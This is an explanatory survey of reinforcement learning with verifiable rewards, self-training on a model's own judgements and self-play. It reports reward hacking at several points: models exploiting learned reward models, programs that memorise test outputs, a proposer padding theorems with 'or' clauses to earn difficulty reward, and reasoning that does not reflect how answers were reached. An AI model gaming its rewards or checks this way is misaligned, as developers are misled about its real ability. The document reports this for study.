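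On the tasks where the reasoning mattered least, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Anyone who reads such reasoning to learn how the model reached its answer could be misled. Fine-tuning on a small set of good reasoning before RLVR reduced the problem, and so did an extra reward for reasoning that affected the answer. The main results come from a model with 3 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently on harder tasks.

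R1-Zero's rewards also did not cover readability, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy.

DeepSeek avoided rewards from learned models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long training. R1 also had to be helpful in general conversation, where no answer key exists, so the company used a model of human preferences there. It limited those rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because it had found that more steps could lead R1 to exploit the scoring.

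If a test suite checks only a few fixed inputs, a program that stores the expected outputs gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

### When the verifier checks every step

Formal mathematics closes most of these gaps. In a language such as Lean, a program checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before, so it rejects a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning. The training loop is otherwise the same. The model writes many candidate proofs, trains on those the checker accepts, and then moves on to harder statements. Zelikman and colleagues describe an early system of this kind, which also needed a model with extensive mathematical training and a second model to estimate which partial proofs were promising.

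A proof checker verifies only that a proof establishes the statement as written. If someone accidentally makes a conjecture easier when translating it into Lean, a proof of the easier statement earns full reward. A complete proof is also much harder to find by chance than a numerical answer, so the model may have fewer successes to train on.

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for years or decades. These systems can do more than repeat solutions from their training text, but the proofs do not settle the dispute about RLVR. Pre-training, model size, the amount of computation spent on each problem, and any search or tools around the model may all have contributed. Settling the dispute would require giving the same model, before its reinforcement learning, a comparable number of attempts at the same problems.

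Rare successes are also more useful in mathematical research than in a chatbot. One valid proof in 10,000 attempts may be enough if a checker can pick it out, so a model whose attempts stay varied could be more useful than one that is more reliable on familiar problems.

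## Training on answers the model judges itself

When a task has no answer key, test suite or proof checker, a developer can have the model write several answers to each question and judge them itself, then train it on the ones it rates highest.

There is a good argument that training a model on answers it judges itself shouldn't work. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. For example, software that cleans up a blurred photograph of a number plate can't recover a digit the camera never captured. In a closed loop, the same weights produce both the answers and the judgements, so training on these outputs can't give the model new information about the world.

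A model that has never read that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania can't find it out by questioning itself. But some questions contain everything needed to answer them. The numbers 4,387 and 2,911 determine their product, and a person who works it out learns something useful without receiving new data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains in terms of information theory that no uncertainty about the answer remains once the problem is given, so the model lacks the ability to compute the answer rather than information about it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes self-training as a way to extract "hidden knowledge" that a model holds but cannot easily use. Training can save the result of a long computation in the weights, so that the model reaches it more directly next time.

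### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain from its own judgement. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap = accuracy after the model filters or reweights its answers − accuracy before

Despite the name, "verification" here means the model's own opinion and not an outside check.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If it then accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, it keeps 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones out of every 100. The accepted answers are 75% right, so the gap is 35 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of both kinds, it keeps 24 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which is still 40% right, and the gap is zero. In general, if a share p of the answers is right and the model accepts a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones,

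accuracy of the accepted answers = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

For a given p, the share of accepted answers that are right depends only on the ratio of a to b. Suppose p is 40% and a judge accepts only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then 80% of the answers it accepts are right, even though it rejects most of the right ones.

Song and colleagues measured gaps much smaller than 35 points. They sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pre-trained. With the 72-billion-weight Qwen2 model, three ways of asking for a judgement gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points, because the methods made partly different mistakes.

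On maths problems, the smallest models mostly had no gap or a negative one, even though they could solve some of the problems. For the larger models, Song and colleagues divided the gap by the room left for improvement, since a model that is already 99% right can gain at most one percentage point. With some judging methods, this relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger answering model narrowed it, probably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

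The gap also depends on the task. The table shows results for factual questions and for small sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid.

| Qwen2 model | Factual questions: accuracy | Factual questions: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion weights | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion weights | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

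Judging a factual answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a model gains almost nothing from judging its own factual answers. A sudoku grid is far easier to check than to solve, and the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by checking its solutions. The smaller models couldn't even check grids reliably. Song and colleagues suggest that pre-training text contains many examples of people checking maths but few of them checking sudoku.

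### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Repeating the filtering and training may not keep helping indefinitely. Song and colleagues tested this on school maths problems with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size of model.

To see how this can happen, suppose training reproduces the accepted answers exactly and the acceptance rates never change. On some questions the model accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, as before. On others it has a misconception and accepts 20% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones.

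| Rounds of training | Right answers where the model judges well | Right answers where it has a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 13% |
| 2 | 93% | 3% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% |

After three rounds, the answers to any one question are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so there is little left to filter. The final accuracy is roughly the share of questions on which the model's judgement initially favoured the right answer. More rounds cannot change that share unless the judgement improves.

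The real models showed signs of the same process. Over successive rounds, they solved more problems when given one or a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. Song and colleagues think the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

Part of the improvement in accuracy was also unrelated to judgement. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they had learned to put the final answer in the format the test required. In a study that reported only accuracy before and after training, this gain would look like self-improvement.

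### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues studied an even simpler judge, the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. A model could learn from this even though it already uses those probabilities to write, because it chooses one token at a time, and the most likely first token doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts an answer with "First" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.2. It starts with "Let" the other 40% of the time and then continues in the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. A program that picks the most likely token at each step starts with "First" and misses the most likely answer.

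Calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most likely of all possible answers can require an impractical amount of searching. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that moves a model towards the answers it scores highest. In their experiments, the model wrote 50 answers to each question and trained on the one with the highest probability. They compared the trained model with the original model picking the most likely token at each step. Accuracy on contest maths rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and by 9% for Mistral-7B, though the Mistral-7B figure varied a lot between runs. These increases are relative, so a 19% rise would take a score of 40% to about 48%. On school maths, Phi-3.5-Mini gained only 2%. The researchers trained only on combinations of model and task that had already looked promising, so the average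 benefit is probably smaller.

Sharpening fails if the most likely answers aren't the best ones. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so the method favours short answers. GPT-3.5 did worse on school maths when it chose from more samples, because it picked answers with too little reasoning. The model must also write good answers often enough for some to appear among its samples, as it must when an outside check selects the answers. Huang and colleagues proved that this is a basic limit on filtering. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions about the model, that reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the limit by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

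Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict the whole course of such training. They measure a model's uncertainty by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer. The gap G is the average uncertainty of the answers the model writes minus that of the answers it selects. They assume that both kinds of uncertainty fall faster when the gap is larger, and that the written answers catch up with the selected ones. The gap then shrinks exponentially with training time t:

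G(t) ≈ G_final + (G_start − G_final) × e^(−ct)

where c is a positive constant. Most of the progress comes early, and a model that starts with a larger gap can improve more. The curve fitted ten rounds of training closely. However, Sun and colleagues chose the equations by analogy with physics and did not derive them from how neural networks learn, and many processes that level off would fit a curve of this shape. Falling uncertainty is also compatible with a model becoming more certain of wrong answers.

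Accuracy rose in these experiments, from 30.3% to 45.1% for Phi-4-mini on contest maths, but it was measured on the problems used in training. Replacing some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, added another 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for a small Llama model. Whether the outside answers came early or late made little difference. On school maths, where self-training had already brought both small models close to DeepSeek-V3's score, its answers hardly helped.

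### Grades, votes and confidence

Self-rewarding models are the most direct way researchers have tried to turn a model's own judgement into a reward. The model is prompted to grade its own answers, and the grades tend to be generous. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) used much stricter grading. For each question, a Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions and put each through three checks. It first guessed the question from the solution alone and compared its guess with the real question. It then looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally judged whether the solution was correct. It repeated each check five times, and a solution entered the training set only if it passed every time.

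The 4-billion-weight model's score rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026, which is three more problems out of 30, and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another maths contest. These gains averaged 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 when the model simply judged each solution right or wrong. Average gains were 5.6 points in science and 4.2 in programming. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at programming, so the strict checks helped there. Running the same checks on every test question, without training, gave slightly smaller gains on the maths contests and took up to 168 calls to the model per problem.

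However, the gains may overstate what a closed loop can do. Lee and Liang used scores on other tests with known answers to choose which saved copy of each model to report, so the process used some outside information. Some starting scores also look low. Before training, the 8-billion-weight model did worse at programming than the 4-billion-weight one, scoring 38.6% against 45.1% on one test. If the models were running out of space on long answers, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish them.

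Majority voting avoids grading. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. If 40% of the answers are right and the wrong ones are scattered over many values, training rewards the right answer. But if another 45% share one wrong value, training rewards that value and makes it even more common. As in DeepSeek's group-relative method, the model stops learning from a question once all its attempts receive the same reward. With majority voting, this happens when the model always gives the same answer, right or wrong. The reward is then at its maximum, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell whether the answer is right.

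A third approach uses the model's confidence as the reward. In a comparison of maths scores in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), one such method, INTUITOR, brought a pre-trained Qwen2.5 model to 75% on MATH-500, a set of contest problems. That is about the same as the 73.5% scored by Alibaba's own chatbot version. The approach has the same weakness as voting, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer receives a high reward for it.

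### Gains from random rewards

Results on Qwen models need particular caution. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward, including some that should have been useless.

| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers | 27.1 |
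| A wrong answer that had won such a vote | 24.1 |
| Answers picked by a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards compared very well with rewards based on true answers, but they beat random rewards by less than six points. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, however, gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, the useless rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true answers had a clear advantage.

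Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model often wrote its reasoning as Python code, which it could not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, but this increase can't fully explain the improvement in accuracy. At those success rates, writing every answer with code would add about 11.5 points, roughly half of the improvement from random rewards.

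On average, a random reward pushes equally for and against every answer, so it is also unclear why it would favour any habit. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, the rule that limits how far one batch of training can change a probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

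*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the effect of clipping is too small and that strong models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the benefit to contamination, where the model has already seen the test problems in pre-training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave the Qwen model steady gains.

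Contamination can't account for every case, because Mao and colleagues saw large gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They used true and random rewards to train versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development. The version saved at the end of the main stage of pre-training initially solved 2.5% of the problems. True rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. A version saved slightly later, after the developers had begun training on selected, higher-quality text, initially solved 13.5% and gained 26.8 points from random rewards.

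Four of the eight runs reached 59% or more and produced most of that average gain, but a developer without the right answers couldn't have known which runs to keep. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three copies.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. One copy of the model still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The training apparently helped the model use arithmetic it had already learned, but only when the prompt indicated what kind of task to practise.

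*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved. Whatever the cause, an improvement after training on votes, confidence or self-assigned grades doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information, especially if the only model tested was a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues tried an existing majority-vote method on ten models and found consistent gains for the Qwen models but often none for the others. They recommend testing several model families and comparing the results with those from a random reward. Even that may not be enough if the tasks are too narrow, since useless rewards also helped a Llama model on two types of logic task in *Mirage or Method?* (2025).

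### A closed loop compared with true labels

Qi and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested self-training on puzzles with a definite solution and compared it with training on true labels. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, so her statement that he is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

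In the basic method, the model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. A solution counted as right if the model accepted it in at least a set share of its judgements, such as 60%, and as wrong if the model rejected it in at least that share. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model to make the accepted solutions more likely relative to the rejected ones. In a variant, the model criticised and revised its rejected solutions, and the researchers trained it on the cases where it rejected one version and accepted the next.

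The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, on new puzzles with two to eight people.

| Training puzzles | Source of the labels | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| 2–3 people, one round | The model | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| 2–3 people, one round with revision | The model | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
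| 2–3 people, three rounds | The model | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 | The model, both times | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| 2–3 people, one round | True solutions | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 | The model, then true solutions | 80.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 | True solutions, both times | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

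Qi and colleagues describe a gap of 8 to 13 points between self-training and training on true labels. The 13-point gap is between one round of self-training and two rounds of training, at least one of them with true labels. When both methods had the same number of rounds, training on true labels scored 5.9 points higher after one round, or 4.4 if the model revised its solutions, and 8.5 points higher after two.

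The last two rows have the same average, so when the second round used true labels, using them in the first round too made no overall difference. True labels mattered a lot in the second round, when the puzzles were harder. After a first round with true labels, a second round with the model's own labels changed the average by between −1.2 and +1.4 points, depending on the share of judgements required.

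The self-training figures in the table are also the best of several settings. In the third round of training on the easier puzzles, the average ranged from 40.4% to 44.1% depending on the setting, so with a poor choice the model did no better than after one round. Choosing the best setting requires true answers, which a strict closed loop doesn't have.

Self-training worked much better for the larger model. Gemma 3 1B started at 7.8% and reached at most 8.4% with its own labels, compared with 12.5% with true ones. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 51.1% with its own labels, and to 52.8% with revision, close to the 53.6% it reached after one round of training with true labels. That gap might widen with further training, since a second round with true labels gained the 4B model another 6.7 points.

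Self-training also left the 4B model's success rate over 32 attempts largely unchanged, which fits the idea of sharpening. The model became more likely to give solutions it could already find but seldom found new ones.

The gains were smaller on ordinary maths. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on its own judgements of answers to 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts, many of which had no simple answer to check. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems with tables of data, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on school maths. Qwen2.5-7B gained between 0.4 and 2.5 points on the four maths tests and lost half a point on Knights and Knaves. The gains were levelling off by 40,000 questions.

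Lee and Liang also took their questions from OpenThoughts but reported gains several times as large. Their filter was much stricter, and their Qwen3 models had already learned to write long reasoning, which may have given the models more to check. The two studies also used different tests, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the filter.

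## Models that set their own problems

Self-training needs a supply of questions, and in the experiments so far the questions came from outside the loop. Any fixed set eventually stops being useful, because the model's attempts at a given problem are increasingly all right or all wrong, which leaves group-relative training no differences to learn from. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a theorem-proving model on 3,323 problems with ordinary reinforcement learning. After four million attempts, about 1,200 per problem, the model had never solved 1,346 of them.

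Developers can pay for more problems, and *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have considered spending over $1 billion a year on training environments, which are interactive tasks with automatic scoring. It would be cheaper to have a model both write and solve the problems. In this kind of self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems of a useful difficulty. Once the solver has mastered one kind of problem, the proposer gets no reward for it and has to write something harder.

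Models can set their own problems much more easily in board games. When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and the rules determined which moves were legal and who had won. An opponent can make a game harder only by playing better, whereas a model that writes problems in ordinary language can make them harder by making them ambiguous, impossible or needlessly long. These problems also don't come with right answers.

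### Rewarding the proposer

Most systems of this kind reward the proposer for problems that the solver sometimes fails. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), the solver attempts each new problem several times. If a share s of the attempts is right,

proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have no right answers to compare with. They use the share p of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer:

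proposer's reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

| Share right (Absolute Zero) or in agreement (R-Zero) | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives its highest reward to problems that the solver almost never gets right, while R-Zero gives its highest reward to problems on which half the solver's answers agree. Right-or-wrong results also vary most at that halfway point, which gives the solver the most contrast between right and wrong answers to learn from. Neither reward measures whether a problem is worth learning to solve.

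### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

In Absolute Zero, one model is both proposer and solver, and all the problems concern short Python programs. For example, the proposer might write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, along with the input 3, 1, 3. Python runs the program and returns 1, 3. The solver may then have to predict this output from the program and the input, or find any input that produces it. In a third type of task, the solver sees some input-output pairs and a short description and has to write the program, which Python tests on other pairs.

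Python supplies the answers by running the code, so the proposer cannot attach a wrong answer to a problem. Zhao and colleagues also reject programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different results when run twice. They provided only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

R-Zero uses two copies of a model, a proposer that writes maths problems and a solver that answers them. In each round, the trained proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct, and adds the question to the solver's training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match that answer. This removes questions that are too easy, as well as many that are ambiguous or make no sense, since those tend to produce scattered answers. The answers used for training can still be wrong, since only three of the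 ten have to match.

The table shows average scores before training and at the reported result. Absolute Zero's averages cover programming and maths, while R-Zero's cover a different set of maths tests, so only the changes within each row are meaningful.

| Method | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
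| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-3B, derived from Llama | 26.6 | 29.3 |

The 7B Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. It improved by 15.2 points in maths and only 5.0 in programming, although all its training tasks were about code. The training may have taught reasoning skills that carry over to maths, but random rewards can also raise the maths scores of Qwen2.5 models. Llama models gained much less from both Absolute Zero and random rewards. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points from Absolute Zero and 4.5 from reinforcement learning on existing maths problems.

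Part of R-Zero's 6.5-point gain also came from practice on model-written questions, regardless of whether the proposer was trained. The 4B model reached 45.0 with an untrained proposer, so training the proposer accounts for about four of those points.

The two methods differ more in how long they keep working. On tests similar to its training tasks, Absolute Zero's 3B model levelled off at around 200 training steps, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving. R-Zero's models got worse after one to three rounds, as their average maths scores show:

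| Starting model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The larger models took longer to decline, but models of every size made most of their improvement in the first round. Unreliable answers are one possible cause of the decline, but they can't be the only problem with self-play, because training can also stall when every answer is checked perfectly.

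### A guide for the proposer

Bailey and colleagues studied this with computer-checked proofs in Lean. Their goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives three roles to copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained extensively on Lean proofs.

For each theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier. The solver makes eight attempts at each original and new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The third copy, the guide, scores each new theorem for quality and does not change during training.

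The proposer's reward is a product:

proposer's reward = difficulty reward × guide's score

The difficulty reward is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, but it is zero for theorems that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% of each batch. The guide rates how useful the new theorem would be for proving the original one, from 0 to 5. It adds as many as two points for a simple conclusion and one point if the theorem has no unnecessary assumptions. A theorem with a very complicated conclusion scores zero overall.

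Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of its eight attempts, so the difficulty reward is 0.75. If the guide gives the theorem 4 for usefulness and full marks for clarity, its score is 7 and the proposer's reward is 5.25. A tangled theorem of the same difficulty gets no reward. The difficulty reward is multiplied by the guide's score, so the proposer can't make up for a useless theorem by getting the difficulty right.

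Training ran for 200 rounds, far longer than in earlier work. To estimate where progress would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved at least once after C generations, where a generation is one text written by the model:

share proved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share, A is the level the curve approaches, and C_mid and B set how quickly it gets there. The estimated final level was 67.1%, 7% higher than for reinforcement learning alone. Self-play passed the estimated limit of reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. It also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning had never proved, although it used about twice as many generations.

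After 6.3 million generations, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight prover did in four attempts at each. This comparison overstates the small model's relative ability, because it had trained on these same theorems, made about 1,600 attempts at each, and got credit for any proof it found along the way. But the number of attempts may not matter to someone who mainly wants proofs of a particular set of theorems.

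### What happened without the guide

When the researchers removed the guide, the proposer learned an easy way to earn its reward. Over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving any one of the statements proves the theorem, so a proposer can probably adjust the difficulty by adding statements without introducing new mathematics. The solver had more usable problems than before but proved fewer of the original theorems.

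The guide had a modest effect on the final result, however. Without it, the estimated limit was 65.5%, 1.6 points lower, and the estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data the curve is fitted to. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem each time mattered more. When the proposer invented theorems freely and had no guide, many were still difficult for the solver, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. A proposer that saw the unsolved theorems but received no training helped only until the solver had mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote.

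The solver can also stall the loop. With a different reinforcement learning method, its attempts quickly became almost identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer then received almost no reward and could not learn, and self-play gave no benefit.

Self-Guided Self-Play also relied on considerable outside help. Lean checked the proofs, and the original theorems came from human-written problems that software had translated into Lean. The researchers developed the guide's scoring rules by reading the proposer's theorems during a long trial run, identifying flaws and telling the guide to penalize them. They used GPT-5 mini to remove theorems that seemed impossible to prove, and trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would write its scores in the right format. Bailey and colleagues expect that a guide would itself have to learn if it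 is to help with the hardest problems.

### False variety

R-Zero penalises repetition, but its penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Diverse* that the proposer can therefore reuse questions from earlier rounds, or pose the same problem in different settings. For example, a question about the legs of chickens and rabbits can need the same equations as one about the wheels of vehicles. When the researchers had GPT-4o compare R-Zero's new questions with similar earlier ones, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% over the rounds.

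R-Diverse keeps a record of all past questions. A separate model turns each question into a short program that would solve it, and the proposer loses reward if this program resembles earlier ones. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse raised the average maths score from 42.6 to 52.6 in five rounds and was still improving. From the same model, R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and had fallen to 42.9 by the fifth round.

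This is good evidence that repetition contributes to the decline. Without the penalty for resembling past questions, R-Diverse reached only 49.6. But GPT-4o still judged 53% of R-Diverse's questions to be repeats at the end, and five rounds are too few to show whether the method avoids a plateau or only delays it.

### Too little to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, give a more general explanation. They argue that self-play stalls when new problems stop containing patterns that the solver can learn. To define this, they imagine describing the training data as briefly as possible to a learner with limited memory and computing time. The description has two parts:

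length of the description = S + H

S is the length of the best model of the data that a given learner could use, and H is the length of what that model fails to predict. Thousands of copies of one easy sum have a low S and a low H. Random digits have a high H but a low S, because they contain no pattern to find. S measures learnable information, so useful training data has a high S. S also depends on the learner, because a pattern that a large model can learn may be effectively noise for a small one.

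Difficulty is an unreliable guide to whether a problem will teach the solver something new. A proposer could set longer and longer multiplications, and the solver would fail more often while practising the same procedure. Theorems made of many parts joined by "or" seem to be an example of this.

Liu, Qi and colleagues estimated S by training a model on the data and adding up how much better it predicted each token after training than when it first saw it. In tasks like Absolute Zero's, writing a program from examples provided much more learnable information than predicting a program's output or finding its input. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated without rising steadily. These were small experiments with a new measure, and they don't show that a lack of learnable information caused the plateau. The researchers also note that learnable patterns may be unrelated to the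 task, so the measure can't replace tests of accuracy.

### Documents and executable environments

Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend letting the solver's improvements feed back into the proposer, increasing the model's size or thinking time as training goes on, and bringing in outside information. Several systems already use outside information. SPICE, one of the methods compared in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), takes passages from a large collection of documents and has the proposer write questions with answers grounded in them. R-Few, the method introduced in that paper, shows R-Zero's proposer some human examples and mixes human-written problems into the solver's training. Liu, Qi and colleagues think a fixed collection of documents will eventually run out too, and would prefer a system that looks for material related to the solver's current mistakes.

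SPADE uses documents to create whole environments. A single model reads a passage, such as a page from a science textbook, and writes a Python program that describes a situation, responds to the solver's actions and awards the score. It also writes a hint that must not give away the answer. The solver plays with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is based on the difference:

benefit of the hint = average score with the hint − average score without it

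A task earns no reward if it is impossible, because the solver fails even with the hint, or if the solver has already mastered it. In one game, the hint raised the solver's average score from 0 to 1. The full reward also favours games the solver wins 40–60% of the time.

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on such games and tested it on eight sets of maths, science, programming and reasoning problems.

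| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without a memory of past games | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Best set of existing environments | 53.0 |
| SPADE without memory or training for the proposer | 40.5 |

SPADE led the existing environments by 5.3 points, compared with less than two points for the 4B and 8B models. Most of its improvement came on automatically generated reasoning puzzles, the tests most like its games, while scores on the AIME contests rose by about one point. The table uses the best saved copy of each reduced version, so those versions' scores are somewhat inflated.

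Documents were essential for variety. By one measure, 100 of SPADE's games were as varied as 68 completely different ones, while 100 games made without documents were only as varied as 4. The version without documents once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Variety alone was not enough, though, because the version with an untrained proposer and no memory had equally varied games and still ended up worse than the original model. The fixed games from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, helped until about step 175 of 400, after which the benefit faded. This supports the idea that the problems have to change as the solver improves.

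### How far "zero data" is accurate

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both claim to use zero data, which is true only in the sense that nobody gave the models questions and answers for this stage of training. The models had already learned a great deal of mathematics and code in pre-training, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random weights. People also chose the types of task, the rewards and the filters, and Absolute Zero depends on Python for every answer.

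The label fits *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) less well. J-Zero extends self-play to open-ended tasks such as creative writing by training a judge alongside the proposer and the solver. It improved for ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. However, the judge started as a reward model already trained on outside data about which answers people prefer. With this judge left unchanged, a 4B model averaged 52.7 on tasks with checkable answers, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero and 54.4 for the full method. Most of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero on those tasks therefore did not require training the judge through self-play.

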